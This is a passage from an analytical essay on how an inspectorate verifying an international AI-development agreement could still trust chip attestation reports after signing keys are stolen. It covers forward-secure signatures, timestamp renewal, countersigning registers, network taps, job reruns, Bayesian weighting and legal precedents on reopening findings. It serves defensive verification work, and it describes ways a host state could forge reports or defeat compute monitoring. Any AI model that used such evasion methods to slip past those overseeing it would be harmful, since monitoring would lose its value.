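Forward-secure signatures give the same protection with a single public key. Mihir Bellare and Sara Miner published the first practical scheme in 1999. The signer divides the key's life into periods and replaces the private key at the end of each one. Every signature includes its period number, so if the periods are months, a signature made with June's key won't verify as one from May.

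In Bellare and Miner's scheme, the private key is a set of numbers, and the signer updates each number s by squaring it:

sⱼ₊₁ = sⱼ² mod N

Here j is the period, N is the product of two large secret primes, and "mod N" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by N. Squaring is easy, but recovering sⱼ from sⱼ₊₁ requires computing a square root modulo N, which is as hard as factoring N. After computing sⱼ₊₁, the signer erases sⱼ.

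Someone who steals a forward-secure key of Bellare and Miner's design can compute every later key but no earlier one, so reports signed before the theft remain protected. AMD's chain of secrets works in the opposite direction, protecting reports signed after an update.

If the site in the thirty-report example had used a forward-secure key with monthly periods, a thief who first copied the key on 1 October of year 2 could forge report 22 or any later report, but not reports 1 to 21. The inspectorate could then keep 21 reports instead of nine, because reports 1 to 12 would be safe even without a timestamp or a log entry.

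This result depends on whether the chip erased the old keys before anybody copied them, and a signature can't show that it did. If the host state extracted the key in January of year 1, it could compute all the later keys, and the scheme would offer no protection against it.

The host state could also recover old keys in less obvious ways:

- If the chip stores its current key in encrypted form in outside memory, the state can save a copy every month. Once it learns how to extract the chip's encryption secret, it can decrypt all of them.
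- If the chip derives its first key from a permanent root secret, anyone who extracts the root can compute the whole series.
- If somebody kept the two primes behind N, they can take square roots and work backwards. A chip maker that generated N could do this, and so could a government that compelled the chip maker to hand over the primes.
- If the host state controls when the chip moves to the next period, it can hold the chip in January until it finds a way to extract the January key.

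The inspectorate can deal with the last of these by sending the signal to advance along with its monthly nonce and rejecting any report with the wrong period number. The others depend on the chip maker's design and manufacturing, which the inspectorate would have to check before the chips went into service.

Forward security still helps against a host state that hadn't found the flaw before it was published. When researchers publish an attack, every state with that model of chip learns how to extract its keys. With ordinary keys, each could then rewrite any old report that has no independent proof of date. With properly erased forward-secure keys, only a state that had found the flaw earlier could have forged the older reports. A timestamp gives the same protection to the reports it covers, but somebody has to request it when the report is signed.

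### Renewing evidence before an algorithm fails

All of these tools depend on algorithms that may be broken while the archive is still in use. Someone who can break the signature algorithm can forge both a chip's reports and a timestamping authority's tokens, with any date they like.

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), the standard RFC 4998, deals with archives that may have to last 30 years or more. An archivist builds a Merkle tree from the documents and gets one timestamp for the root, so a single timestamp can cover every attestation report from every chip. Before any of the algorithms weakens, the archivist gets a new timestamp that covers the old one. The new timestamp shows that the old one existed while forging it was still infeasible.

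How much work this takes depends on which part is weakening.

| What is weakening | What the archivist timestamps again | Does the archivist need the original reports? |
|---|---|---|
| The signature algorithm behind the timestamps | The old tokens | No |
| The timestamping authority's certificate, because it is about to expire | The old tokens | No |
| The hash algorithm in the tree | The reports and all the old tokens, with a new hash algorithm | Yes |
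| Only the chip's signature algorithm | Nothing, if the reports already have sound timestamps | No |

Replacing the hash algorithm takes the most work because the archivist has to hash the actual reports again. An attacker who can find collisions in the old algorithm may be able to prepare two reports with the same hash, and a timestamp token for one would then also be valid for the other.

Let bᵢ be the time when somebody could first forge tokens made with algorithm i, and rᵢ the time when the archivist renewed those tokens with the next algorithm. The series is reliable if rᵢ < bᵢ at every step and the latest token is still valid. Gondrom and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm may lose its security before anyone notices. The archivist then does not know bᵢ, and has the same problem as an inspectorate with a stolen key.

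They recommend keeping at least two evidence records, each with a different hash algorithm, timestamping authority and signature algorithm. Using different algorithms matters because a broken algorithm affects every authority that uses it, while a stolen key affects only one. In the arrangement with three authorities, for example, anyone who broke their common algorithm could forge all three tokens.

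Renewal is worthwhile even if it may be too late. If an archivist renews everything on 1 March and later learns that somebody had been able to forge tokens since the previous November, the renewed record will include any forgeries added between those dates. But nobody can add a backdated report after 1 March, so the doubt covers four months instead of continuing to grow.

### The December 2026 disclosure

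The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December 2026 make this more urgent. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. Both had planned to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now plan to finish by the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

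Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the flaws only weaken the affected standards or break them completely. The difference matters to archivists because a weakened algorithm probably leaves time to renew old timestamps, while a broken one might not. The companies' statement that there is no immediate threat to the public suggests there is still time.

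Official deadlines mostly concern new systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January, and that an executive order moved the deadline for the wider federal transition from 2035 to 2030. A data centre that met these deadlines would sign its new reports with a stronger algorithm, but its old reports would still have the old signatures. If the old algorithm were broken in 2028, the only old reports with reliable dates would be those with proof of existence that didn't depend on that algorithm.

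The inspectorate therefore needs a separate, earlier deadline for its archive. It could reasonably copy the companies' target of mid-2027, since they know what the weaknesses are. But that target isn't a forecast of when an attack will arrive, and an inspectorate could renew its archive this month, because doing so is much quicker than replacing the cryptography in a live system.

It also has to choose a signature scheme to renew with. ML-DSA is the obvious candidate because it is one of the US government's post-quantum signature standards. But Otto reports that a few days earlier Anthropic had published a separate result that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA and a related encryption standard, both based on structures called lattices. Anthropic said that the method does not break either standard in practice, but that the company was somewhat less confident in both over the long run.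 According to the December statement, the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to this work.

An inspectorate that followed Gondrom and colleagues' advice could renew one record with ML-DSA and another with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard whose security depends only on hash functions. It could also send the root of its archive to every member state to print and lock away. Those copies would still show that the archive existed even if every signature algorithm were broken, as long as the hash function remained secure.

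Renewal preserves the dates the archive can already prove but can't supply missing ones. If the inspectorate in the thirty-report example renewed everything on 1 August of year 3, reports 13 to 30 would keep their original dates. Reports 1 to 12 would get their first independent proof of existence, dated 1 August of year 3. That is too late for any cut-off the inspectorate might choose. From then on, however, nobody, including the inspectorate, could replace those twelve files without being caught.

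## The view that independent evidence should decide

A timestamp can show that a report existed in October, but not who signed it. On this view, the inspectorate should stop trying to identify the signer from the signature and consider what else it knows about October. No finding should have depended on one key, and any that did loses its support once the key is suspect. A finding can survive if other evidence agrees with the report, even if nobody ever learns when the key was stolen.

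Baker and colleagues plan for this. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features in AI chips
- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, though the technical layers still need a lot of research before they could withstand a determined state. Attestation reports belong to the first layer, and a stolen attestation key needn't affect the other five layers.

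Most of the independent evidence has to exist before anyone suspects that a key was stolen. The inspectorate can interview an engineer two years after the events in question, but it can't go back and install a power meter. The evidence can come from a second check on each signature or from a separate record of the computing itself.

### A register that countersigns each report

Just and van Oorschot proposed a trusted register, a third party that countersigns each signature after checking something other than the signing key. In one version, the signer and the register share a second secret, K. For a monthly attestation report m, it would work like this:

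1. The chip signs the report, which gives c = Sign(sk, m).
2. The signer computes z = MAC(K, c), a short code that only someone with K can produce, and sends c and z to the register.
3. The register recomputes z. If the two codes match, it signs c and returns the countersignature r.
4. The inspectorate accepts the report only if both c and r verify.

A thief who has only sk can produce c but not z, and so never gets a countersignature. This protection depends on K being hard to steal along with sk. Just and van Oorschot recommend using a different algorithm for K and storing it separately from sk, because one physical attack could otherwise take both keys. Keeping K inside the AI chip would add little protection against a flaw like Foreshadow, so a sealed device from another manufacturer would be better. The second check doesn't have to be cryptographic. Just and van Oorschot suggest that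 the signer could phone the register, and an inspector who watches the chip produce its monthly report could also provide this check.

Another version needs no second secret. The register stores the time of the signer's last signature, and the signer has to quote that time when requesting the next countersignature. If a thief has used the key in between, the stored time will have changed, and the owner's next request won't match it.

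The owner discovers the forgery only at that next request, so Just and van Oorschot add two rules. The owner must check in with the register at least once every T days, and recipients must wait T days before they accept a signature. The owner can then detect any forgery before anyone relies on it. The owner also can't disown a signature after the waiting period, because they have already had the chance to object.

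Just and van Oorschot admit that the delay would be impractical for many uses, and recommend the scheme for transactions such as mergers and property sales. The scheme would suit an inspectorate well, since a 31-day period would only delay the recording of October's finding until the end of November.

A host state that forges its own reports won't complain about them, but the scheme would still constrain it. After one forged report, the time stored in the real chip is no longer the right one to quote, so the state has to keep forging reports every month or alter the stored time.

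### A signature hidden inside another

In *Signature-in-signature* (2021), Błaśkiewicz, Kutyłowski and Słowik designed a second check that needs no register. They rejected both hard revocation and using the revocation date as a cut-off.

Their example uses Schnorr signatures. For each message M, the signer picks a fresh number k and computes

e = Hash(M, gᵏ) and s = k − e·x mod q

Here x is the private key, and g and q are public numbers. The signature is the pair (s, e). Anyone who knows x can compute k = s + e·x mod q. Normally k is random, so this reveals nothing of interest. In the new scheme, the device first signs M with a second private key, y, and packs this inner signature into k. To anyone without x, the result looks like an ordinary signature.

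If x leaks, the owner can separate the device's signatures from the thief's:

1. The owner collects every signature that the device made and publishes their hashes.
2. The owner reveals Y, the public key for the inner signatures, which has been secret until now.
3. An examiner uses x to recover k from each signature and unpacks the inner signature.
4. The examiner accepts the signature if the inner one verifies with Y.

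The hashes have to come first because an attacker who sees Y may be able to work out y and forge inner signatures too. The inner signature has to fit inside k, so the inner key is at most about half as long as the outer one and is easier to break. Keeping Y secret makes up for this. Błaśkiewicz and colleagues argue that a thief who has x can unpack the genuine inner signatures, but can't derive Y from them or test whether a forgery would pass.

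If the chip in the thirty-report example had signed this way, the inspectorate could check all 30 reports without knowing when the theft happened. Even reports 1 to 12, which have no timestamps, could pass. The examiner would need x itself, but by July of year 3 researchers have published a way to extract it.

The difficulty is again who holds the second secret, y. In the paper's design, the device's owner generates y and loads it onto the device. A host state that generated y could forge both layers. The chip maker could generate y instead, but an attack that reads x out of the chip would probably read y as well. The scheme gives better protection against a mathematical attack that computes private keys from public ones, because the attacker has no Y to start from.

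Błaśkiewicz and colleagues present their scheme as a draft and note that courts would need new procedures to use it. They also mention an extension that links the signatures, so that an owner who hid one during the re-check would leave a visible gap. An inspectorate would want that extension, since a host state might want to omit an incriminating report.

### Noticing that somebody else has used the key

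Milner, Cremers and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets*, studied when a system can detect misuse of a key with no false alarms, so that it can revoke the key automatically. Copying a key doesn't change the original, so nobody can detect a thief who never visibly uses the copy. A thief who does use it can be detected if two messages contradict each other, such as two different reports that both carry the number 22, or if the signer sees a message with its signature that it knows it never sent.

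Anyone who keeps the old messages can find a contradiction between them, but only the signer can identify a message it didn't send. In an inspection, the signer's operators work for the host state, so the inspectorate can't rely on them to report forgeries. It should instead have the chips produce reports that any forgery would contradict.

Counting is the simplest way to do this. Milner and colleagues mention a late 17th-century lock by John Wilkes that counted how often it had been opened. A chip could likewise number its reports. But a thief who controls the messages between two parties can sometimes make their counters match again, leaving no sign of the forgery.

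Linking the reports in a hash chain, as Haber and Stornetta did with timestamps, exposes a thief who forges a report and then goes back to using the real chip. The real chip has no record of the forged October report, so the hash in its November report won't match the archive.

Inspectors could therefore make an unannounced visit, read the current hash from the chip, and compare it with the archive. A mismatch would mean that at least one archived report did not come from the chip, or that the chip's record had changed. The test would fail if the host state could write the expected value into the chip's memory, which is plausible for a state that can already read the chip's keys.

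A mismatch may also not show whose key the thief misused. In Milner and colleagues' example of two parties exchanging signed messages, one party can't tell whether a wrong hash came from misuse of its own key or the other's. If an inspectorate also signed its requests, a host state could blame the mismatch on theft of the inspectorate's key.

### Recording the work first and judging it later

A second check on the signature supports the report, but it can't correct a false report signed by the right chip, as in the Mior attack. The inspectorate needs evidence of the computing itself to correct such a report.

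Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates capturing evidence from judging it. In outline:

1. Network taps copy the traffic between the AI servers and the outside world, and compute hashes of it.
2. The hashes go to the inspectorate and the host state, which both record when they arrived. The host state also checks that the taps send nothing else.
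3. The host state keeps the traffic itself, with a manifest that lists which parts belong to which job.
4. At any later date, the inspectorate picks some hashes at random, and the host state has to supply the matching data to a sealed computing facility on its own site.
5. The facility checks the data against the hashes, reruns the job, compares the result with the recorded output, and tests whether the agreement allowed the job.

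By default, the inspectorate learns only whether the sample passed. It never sees the prompts or the model.

The hashes commit the host state to its October records before it knows which ones the inspectorate will choose. The state can't swap in different data later unless it can break the hash function. None of this relies on the AI chips' attestation keys. The taps sign their hashes, but the inspectorate has held its own copy of the hashes since October, so a later theft of a tap's key can't change that copy. To convince other governments, the inspectorate could send each of them the root of a Merkle tree built from the hashes.

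Random samples are enough because misreporting on any large scale is hard to hide from them. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspectorate checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the example of 3,200 checks, which have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1% of records. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the site. An inspectorate would need 28,800 checks to have this level of confidence for each of the nine months after 1 October. But if only 0.01% of a month's records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 27% chance of finding one, so the parties have to decide how small a violation matters.

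The hardware that reruns the jobs has to satisfy both sides. Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters, one trusted by the host state, one by the inspectorate and one by a third party, with the facility releasing a result only if they all agree. The heavy computing can run on fast AI chips that nobody trusts. A simple trusted device gives such a chip the inputs but withholds the output that the host state claimed, so a rigged chip can't simply copy it. The device then compares the chip's output with the claimed one.

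*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a check in which the host state must show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. The prediction doesn't have to match the output exactly, but the better it is, the less room the output has to carry hidden results from undeclared work.

Nobody has yet built the complete system. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". They think greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace technical methods that aren't ready.

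### What an inspectorate can still check years later

An inspectorate could rerun a job from year 2 long after the host state had scrapped the chips, by imitating them in software. AI chips don't always give identical results, because they round numbers as they add them, so adding in a different order changes the last digits. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, still reproduced the output of running models bit for bit by imitating several types of Nvidia chip. The method works if the operator recorded the right details and avoided certain operations whose order varies unpredictably.

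| Question about October | What somebody must have kept |
|---|---|
| Does the traffic match the declared jobs? | The hashes, the original traffic, the manifest and any keys needed to decrypt the traffic |
| Did the declared model produce these outputs? | The exact model, its inputs and random seeds, the chip type, software versions, batch sizes and the way the job was split between chips |
| Did the training run happen as declared? | The code, the training data and its order, and saved copies of the model from along the way |
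| Did power use fit the declared work? | Meter readings from October that the host state couldn't alter |
| Do staff remember undeclared work? | A reliable list of who worked there |

To check training, Baker and colleagues describe rerunning the part between two consecutive saved copies of the model. They warn that a host state could submit "training" code that just overwrites the model with values prepared in advance. Inspectors can look for such tricks, but it is unclear which combination of methods would catch them all. The delay helps the inspectorate here, because the host state committed to its records in October and a cheater would have had to anticipate inspection software written years later.

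Under Cankaya's proposal, the host state fails the challenge outright if it can't produce the data or the data doesn't match the hash. If the rerun gives a different output, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the inspectorate investigates.

The taps record only what crosses the cables they monitor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* acknowledges that its taps don't directly prevent secret computing inside the cluster, but they make it hard to get the results out. A secret data centre elsewhere would leave no trace in these records.

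Power readings are easier to collect but are weaker evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that a classifier distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on families of models it hadn't seen. But a state under inspection could design its workloads to mislead the classifier.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, assumed an operator who tries to hide computing. They calculated β, the largest amount of hidden computing that a power record can't rule out, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. On Nvidia A100 chips, β was 1.16 in the worst case, so the power record alone couldn't rule out a hidden job as large as the machine's entire declared capacity. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting the inspectorate rerun declared work under observed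 conditions, β fell to 0.059. If a power log is the only other evidence for October, it shouldn't be enough by itself to uphold the finding.

Physical measurements could also show which chips were in the building. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel identify GPUs by their hardware characteristics, because an attacker with physical access may be able to extract a GPU's keys. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. It could show which chips were there in October only if somebody had taken the measurements that month.

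### How much the evidence is worth after a theft

Suppose that before reading October's report, the inspectorate thinks there is a 5% chance that the host state broke the agreement that month. A compliant state always produces a clean report. A violator with a stolen key can always produce one too, and a violator without a key manages it 5% of the time by some other trick. Let q again be the chance that a violator had the key. Then

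P(clean report | violation) = q + 0.05 × (1 − q)

If q is 50%, this comes to 0.525. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a violation after a clean report is

(0.05 × 0.525) / (0.05 × 0.525 + 0.95) = 2.7%

One independent check would be to rerun a sample of October's recorded jobs. Suppose this check misses 20% of violations, always passes a compliant state, and doesn't depend on the attestation key. If it finds no violations, the 0.525 in the formula becomes 0.525 × 0.2, and the chance of a violation falls to 0.55%.

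| Chance that a violator had the key | After the clean report | After the independent check as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.55% |
| 100% | 5% | 1.04% |

If the inspectorate records a month as compliant only when the chance of a violation is below 1%, the report was enough on its own while the key seemed safe. Once theft is as likely as not, the inspectorate needs both the report and the check. If a violator would certainly have had the key, even the two together fall just short.

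In that last case, the report leaves the chance of a violation at 5%, where it was before the inspectorate read it. The inspectorate has lost a reason for confidence, so if it has no other evidence, it should change October from "compliant" to "undetermined". A rival government would be wrong to announce that the host state had been cheating, because the loss of the report isn't evidence of a violation.

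This assumes that how the evidence was lost is unrelated to whether the state is guilty. That is reasonable when outside researchers publish a flaw in a chip that many countries use, but less so when the host state can't produce records it promised to keep. Suppose violators fail to produce a requested record half the time and compliant states fail 1% of the time. A missing record would then raise the chance of a violation from 2.7% to 58%.

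The independent check may also contradict the clean report. If it catches 80% of violations but raises a false alarm in 5% of compliant months, an alarm would raise the probability of a violation from 2.7% to 31%. That is a good reason to investigate, but compliance would still be more likely than not. Cankaya wants the parties to measure typical false alarms before the system is used, and to agree in advance how an investigation will distinguish a fault from cheating. Otherwise a cheater could dismiss every alarm as a malfunction.

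### Checks that fail together

The calculation multiplies together each check's chance of missing a violation, which is correct only if the checks fail independently. Suppose that whatever let the host state steal the key also lets it defeat the second check every time. With q at 50%, two clean results would then leave a 2.6% chance of a violation, barely below the 2.7% from the report alone, while the inspectorate would think the chance was 0.55%.

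This could easily happen by accident. Some proposals would rerun the old jobs in facilities that use attestation to show that they can be trusted. If those facilities used chips with the same flaw, the second check would rely on the same kind of key that had just failed. Cankaya's three clusters need separate suppliers and little shared software for the same reason. Checks can also depend on the same people. If the host state's guards control access to the chips, the taps and the power meters, bribing the guards or ordering them to cooperate could defeat all three checks.

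Defenders of this view can reply that partial independence is still useful. Attacking three different systems is harder than attacking one, and a state that wants to stay hidden has to succeed against all of them every time. But the inspectorate should test for shared weaknesses before it multiplies probabilities as if the systems were independent. Interviews and intelligence are valuable because they have little in common with the hardware.

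### Disputed starting points

Rival governments won't agree on the 5%. A hostile government might start at 30% and an ally at 1%. With q at 50%, a clean report and a clean check would lower the hostile government's estimate to 4.3% and the ally's to 0.11%. If both used the 1% threshold, they would reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

The inspectorate can avoid some of this by publishing the strength of the evidence separately from its conclusion. In this example, two clean results are about 9.5 times as likely from a compliant state as from a violator, and each government can apply that ratio to its own initial odds. More evidence also narrows the gap between the governments' estimates. Another clean result from an independent check of the same quality would lower even the hostile government's estimate to 0.9%.

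The governments would still argue about q. They have a better chance of agreeing on how often a check misses violations, since they can hire teams to try to beat it. They would be wise to run those tests before a dispute, when neither side knows which result will help it.

### The cost of keeping records, and the secrets in them

The cost of storage depends on what the host state has to keep. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the prompts and outputs of a large model adds on the order of 0.01% to the cost of running it, assuming the operator reuses each drive after a month. If the agreement required the data to stay on the drive permanently, storage would add about 0.2% at the same prices, which is still small.

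Recording the traffic between the chips themselves would cost far more. At 100 gigabytes per second, a single tap would produce about 260,000 terabytes in a 30-day month, enough to fill nearly $12 million worth of drives at the price Baker and colleagues use. The host state would have to settle for keeping samples, or records from which it could reproduce the rest.

Confidentiality is a harder problem than cost. The archive could contain medical records, classified documents and the models themselves, and the longer it exists, the more chances thieves have to steal them. Cankaya notes that the sealed facility needs stricter protection than the data centre, because it contains devices that the inspectorate controls, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. A faulty result can leak one bit, so the parties would need to limit how many faults they tolerate.

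Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for the facility, because they would show that a job produced the recorded output without revealing the model or the private data. Cankaya cites a system that takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, the 28,800 checks for the nine doubtful months would take ten GPUs about 27 days. Larger models would take longer, and nobody has shown how to reproduce a chip's exact rounding efficiently inside such a proof.

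Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data only briefly, perhaps for days, if no discrepancies appear. That would protect users, but a theft may come to light years later, after the evidence that this view relies on has been destroyed. They also suggest a compromise in which the inspectorate chooses a random sample from the hashes and the host state keeps only the matching data. With 3,200 records from each month, the inspectorate could still detect widespread misreporting years later. But if a whistleblower then accused the host state of running one forbidden job on 14 October, the sample would probably contain no data from that job.

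## The view that findings stand until a violation is shown

Sometimes no independent evidence remains. If the host state deleted October's records before anybody suspected a theft, the inspectorate may never learn whether October's report was genuine. Supporters of finality say the inspectorate should leave its finding of compliance in place until somebody shows that the host state broke the agreement. They would replace the chips and treat future reports more carefully, but they wouldn't undo a decision the inspectorate made properly with the evidence it had.

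### The case for leaving findings closed

If an inspectorate finds no violation for two years, a rival government might act on those findings by selling the host state more chips or cancelling a programme it had kept going as a precaution. The rival can't easily reverse either step when a laboratory publishes a new attack, and it would be slower to take them if it expected the inspectorate to reopen old findings. Courts protect their judgments for a similar reason. Mujuzi, in *The International Court of Justice's Jurisdiction to Review Its Judgments*, quotes the rule that a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that settles disputes between states, is "final and without appeal".

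A published attack also shows only that someone could have forged a report. Losing the report removes a reason for confidence, as the earlier probability calculation showed, but isn't evidence of a violation. Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers published five of the attacks described earlier. An inspectorate that reopened its archive after each one, for every state with the affected chips, would be reviewing old months almost continuously.

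Reopening findings whenever a key is compromised would also invite abuse. A government that wanted to embarrass a rival could pay for research on the rival's model of chip and time the publication for the week before a vote. A guilty state could leak its own key to discredit an incriminating report. Finality defeats both tactics because a compromised key reopens neither findings of compliance nor findings of violation.

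The rule is weak because it puts the burden of proof on the people with the least access to evidence. Most of the evidence of what happened in October is in the host state's data centre. If the state forged October's report, a finding based on that forgery now protects the state.

Taken literally, the rule also leads to an absurd result. Suppose investigators prove that October's report is a forgery but can't discover what the site was doing that month. Nobody has shown a violation, so October stays on record as compliant because of a report known to be false. Even the ICJ, which rarely reopens its judgments, requires less than proof of a violation to reopen one.

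### Article 61 and a stolen key

Article 61 of the ICJ's Statute lets a state ask the Court to revise a judgment. In *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 11 July 1996* (2003), the ICJ listed the conditions, and an application fails if it misses any of them:

- the application is based on the discovery of a fact
- the fact is "of such a nature as to be a decisive factor"
- neither the Court nor the state asking for revision knew the fact at the time of the judgment
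- that ignorance wasn't due to negligence
- the state applies within six months of the discovery and within ten years of the judgment.

The Court first decides whether the application meets the conditions, and only then reconsiders the judgment. It can also require the state to comply with the existing judgment before revision proceedings open, so a state can't count on an application to suspend its obligations.

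In 1996 the ICJ ruled that it had jurisdiction over Bosnia's suit against Yugoslavia under the Genocide Convention. The United Nations admitted Yugoslavia as a new member in November 2000, and Yugoslavia then applied for revision of the 1996 judgment. It argued that its admission showed that in 1996 it had been neither a party to the Court's Statute nor bound by the relevant part of the Convention. In 2003 the Court rejected the application by ten votes to three. It held that a fact that arises years after a judgment isn't "new" under Article 61, whatever its legal consequences, and that Yugoslavia was only drawing legal conclusions from later events.

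An inspectorate that adopted Article 61 would have to be equally careful about which fact it meant. In the thirty-report example, each finding is assumed to date from the day of its report.

| Alleged fact | Did it exist at the time of the finding? | Is it decisive? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers published the attack on 1 July of year 3 | No, for all 30 | The question doesn't arise |
| The chips had a flaw from delivery | Yes, for all 30 | Doubtful, since it shows only that forgery was possible |
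| Somebody stole the key on 1 October of year 2 | Yes for findings 22–30, no for 1–21 | Probably, if the finding relied mainly on the report |
| Report 25 is a forgery | Yes, for finding 25 | Yes, unless other evidence supports the finding by itself |

The publication fails for the same reason as Yugoslavia's admission to the United Nations. The flaw is a stronger candidate, because it was physically present in the chips all along and the publication only revealed it.

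The third row shows that the findings for year 1 can be sound even though the surviving files prove nothing. Under a cut-off rule, reports 1 to 12 stay indeterminate, but the inspectorate read them in year 1. If the theft happened on 1 October of year 2, the thief can't have written what the inspectorate read, even if somebody has since replaced the files. This is an advantage of looking at the finding instead of the file, provided the inspectorate kept an honest record of what it saw.

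It is harder to say how much doubt makes a fact "decisive". The closest case is the ICJ's *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 11 September 1992* (2003), which concerned the reliability of old documents. A chamber of the Court had settled the border between El Salvador and Honduras in 1992, relying partly on copies of a Spanish naval chart and an expedition report from a museum in Madrid. El Salvador applied for revision after finding other copies in a Chicago library, arguing that the differences undermined the Madrid copies. The chamber held that the differences were minor and gave no reason to doubt the Madrid copies. By that standard, a general suspicion about a type of chip probably wouldn't reopen a finding, but evidence that somebody had used this particular key might.

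The knowledge condition would exclude some of the likeliest applicants. A host state that stole its own key knew about the theft. Any rival that found the flaw in year 1 and kept it for spying also knew the key was vulnerable, although nobody is likely to prove what an intelligence agency knew. The six-month limit could also expire before a flaw became public. Intel knew about Foreshadow for seven months before the public did, so a government that Intel had told at the start would have run out of time to apply before publication.

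Every other application could fail for negligence. Baker and colleagues had warned that AI chips aren't secure enough for this purpose, as had MIRI, and Intel and AMD publicly state that they don't promise to prevent physical attacks. A state that relied on the chips anyway can hardly claim it didn't know they could fail. An agreement that borrowed Article 61 would have to specify that a general warning doesn't count as knowledge of a particular flaw, or no application would ever succeed.

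Few requests for revision have succeeded at the ICJ. Geiß (2003) noted that until shortly before he wrote, the Court had ruled on revision only once, when it unanimously rejected a request from Tunisia. Requests from Yugoslavia and El Salvador then failed too. States that copied the Court's revision article word for word should expect almost absolute finality.

### Validity at the time of signing

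European Union law on electronic signatures produces a similar result. Under the eIDAS Regulation of 2014, a qualified signature, which has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, depends on a certificate that was valid at the time of signing. If the provider later revokes the certificate, it permanently loses its validity from the moment of revocation. Revoking a certificate in July therefore doesn't invalidate a contract signed in March.

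The regulation also presumes that a qualified timestamp is accurate, so anyone who disputes the time has to show that it is wrong. If a qualified provider causes damage by breaking its duties, the regulation presumes intent or negligence unless the provider proves otherwise. It leaves much of the rest of the burden of proof to national courts. In Germany, a person who denies a qualified signature has to point to facts that raise serious doubts about whether the key's owner made the declaration. The mere possibility that someone else made it is not enough.

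These rules would protect a different party in an inspection. In an ordinary lawsuit, the signer wants to escape a contract, so presuming that the signature is genuine protects the party who relied on it. In an inspection, a host state that submitted a clean report wants it believed, and the inspectorate, which relied on the signature, is the one that doubts it. Applied to clean reports, the German rule would therefore protect the host state, the party under suspicion. It would work as intended only for incriminating reports, where the host state denies its own signature.

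### What inspectors concluded about Iraq and South Korea

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with findings that later turned out to be incomplete. Through a system called safeguards, it checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material peacefully. Its technical staff gather and assess evidence, and its Board of Governors, made up of member states, decides whether a state has failed to comply.

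The IAEA's safeguards conclusions are narrower than they sound. According to *The Safeguards Statement for 2004*, the IAEA draws them for a single year, using the information available for that year. For many states, the conclusion covers only the material they have declared. In 2004, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use for only 21 states.

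Iraq is the reason for much of this caution. During the 1980s, inspectors visited the sites that Iraq had declared and reported no diversion of the material there. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with far wider powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, and in July 1991 the Board found Iraq in non-compliance. It did not have to retract the earlier conclusions, because those were about declared material. The Board made a lasting change to the rules in 1997, when it approved the Model Additional Protocol. This agreement gives inspectors more information and access, both of which the older agreements limited, according to the IAEA.

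South Korea's case is closer to a forged report, because it involved a false entry in the official record. In April and May 1982, scientists at a research reactor in Seoul dissolved a small irradiated fuel assembly to study how to separate plutonium from uranium. On 31 May, South Korea sent the IAEA an inventory that listed the assembly as still in the reactor core. The following year, it reported the assembly as discarded and unirradiated.

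The truth took almost 22 years to come out. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) gives the sequence:

- November 1997: inspectors' samples from the site contain two particles of slightly irradiated uranium with plutonium
- December 1999: the IAEA raises the matter, and South Korea doesn't acknowledge any plutonium separation
- October 2003: a second set of samples confirms the result
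- 31 March 2004: South Korea admits the experiment.

The IAEA had treated the first result, which was based on two particles, "with some caution" because taking such samples was still a fairly new technique. It looked for a second result, which took six years to get, rather than declaring a violation or dismissing the first.

In August 2004, South Korea also disclosed that scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The IAEA had asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea had refused both times. The scientists had produced only about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, though some of it reached 77% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. South Korea said its government hadn't known.

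The IAEA listed several failures to report, and its Director General called them a matter of serious concern. The Board's chair repeated that phrase in a statement published by the IAEA (2004), but noted that the quantities were small, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was cooperating. The statement contains no finding of non-compliance. In its conclusions for 2004, the IAEA listed South Korea among three states that had failed to report past activities, but concluded that the declared material in those states was accounted for.

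The IAEA added a new finding about 1982 but did not change its conclusions for earlier years. South Korea corrected its accounts, and inspectors sealed the dismantled equipment. But the IAEA could not confirm how much uranium metal South Korea had made, because the laboratories no longer existed.

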